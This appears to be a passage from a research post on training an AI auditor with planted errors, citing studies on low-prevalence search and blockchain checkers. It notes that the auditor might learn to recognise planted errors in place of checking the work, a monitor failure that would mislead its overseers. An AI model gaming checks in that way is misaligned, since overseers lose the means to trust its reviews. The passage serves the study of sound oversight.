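The auditor might learn to recognise planted errors instead of checking the work. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) similarly warns that if only certain participants in a blockchain plant mistakes, checkers may examine only those participants' submissions. A bug that a model plants may also look different from one a coder makes by accident.

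Human checkers also miss more when there is less to find, and planting targets for them has had mixed results. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one set of experiments tested several remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, though they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at improving detection than having two people screen each case.

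Unlike rewards based on tests, planted errors can teach an auditor to flag faults that the tests miss. A builder can take a program that handles leap years correctly, remove the leap-year rule, and reward the auditor for noticing, even if the altered program passes every test. This works only for faults that the builder thinks to plant.
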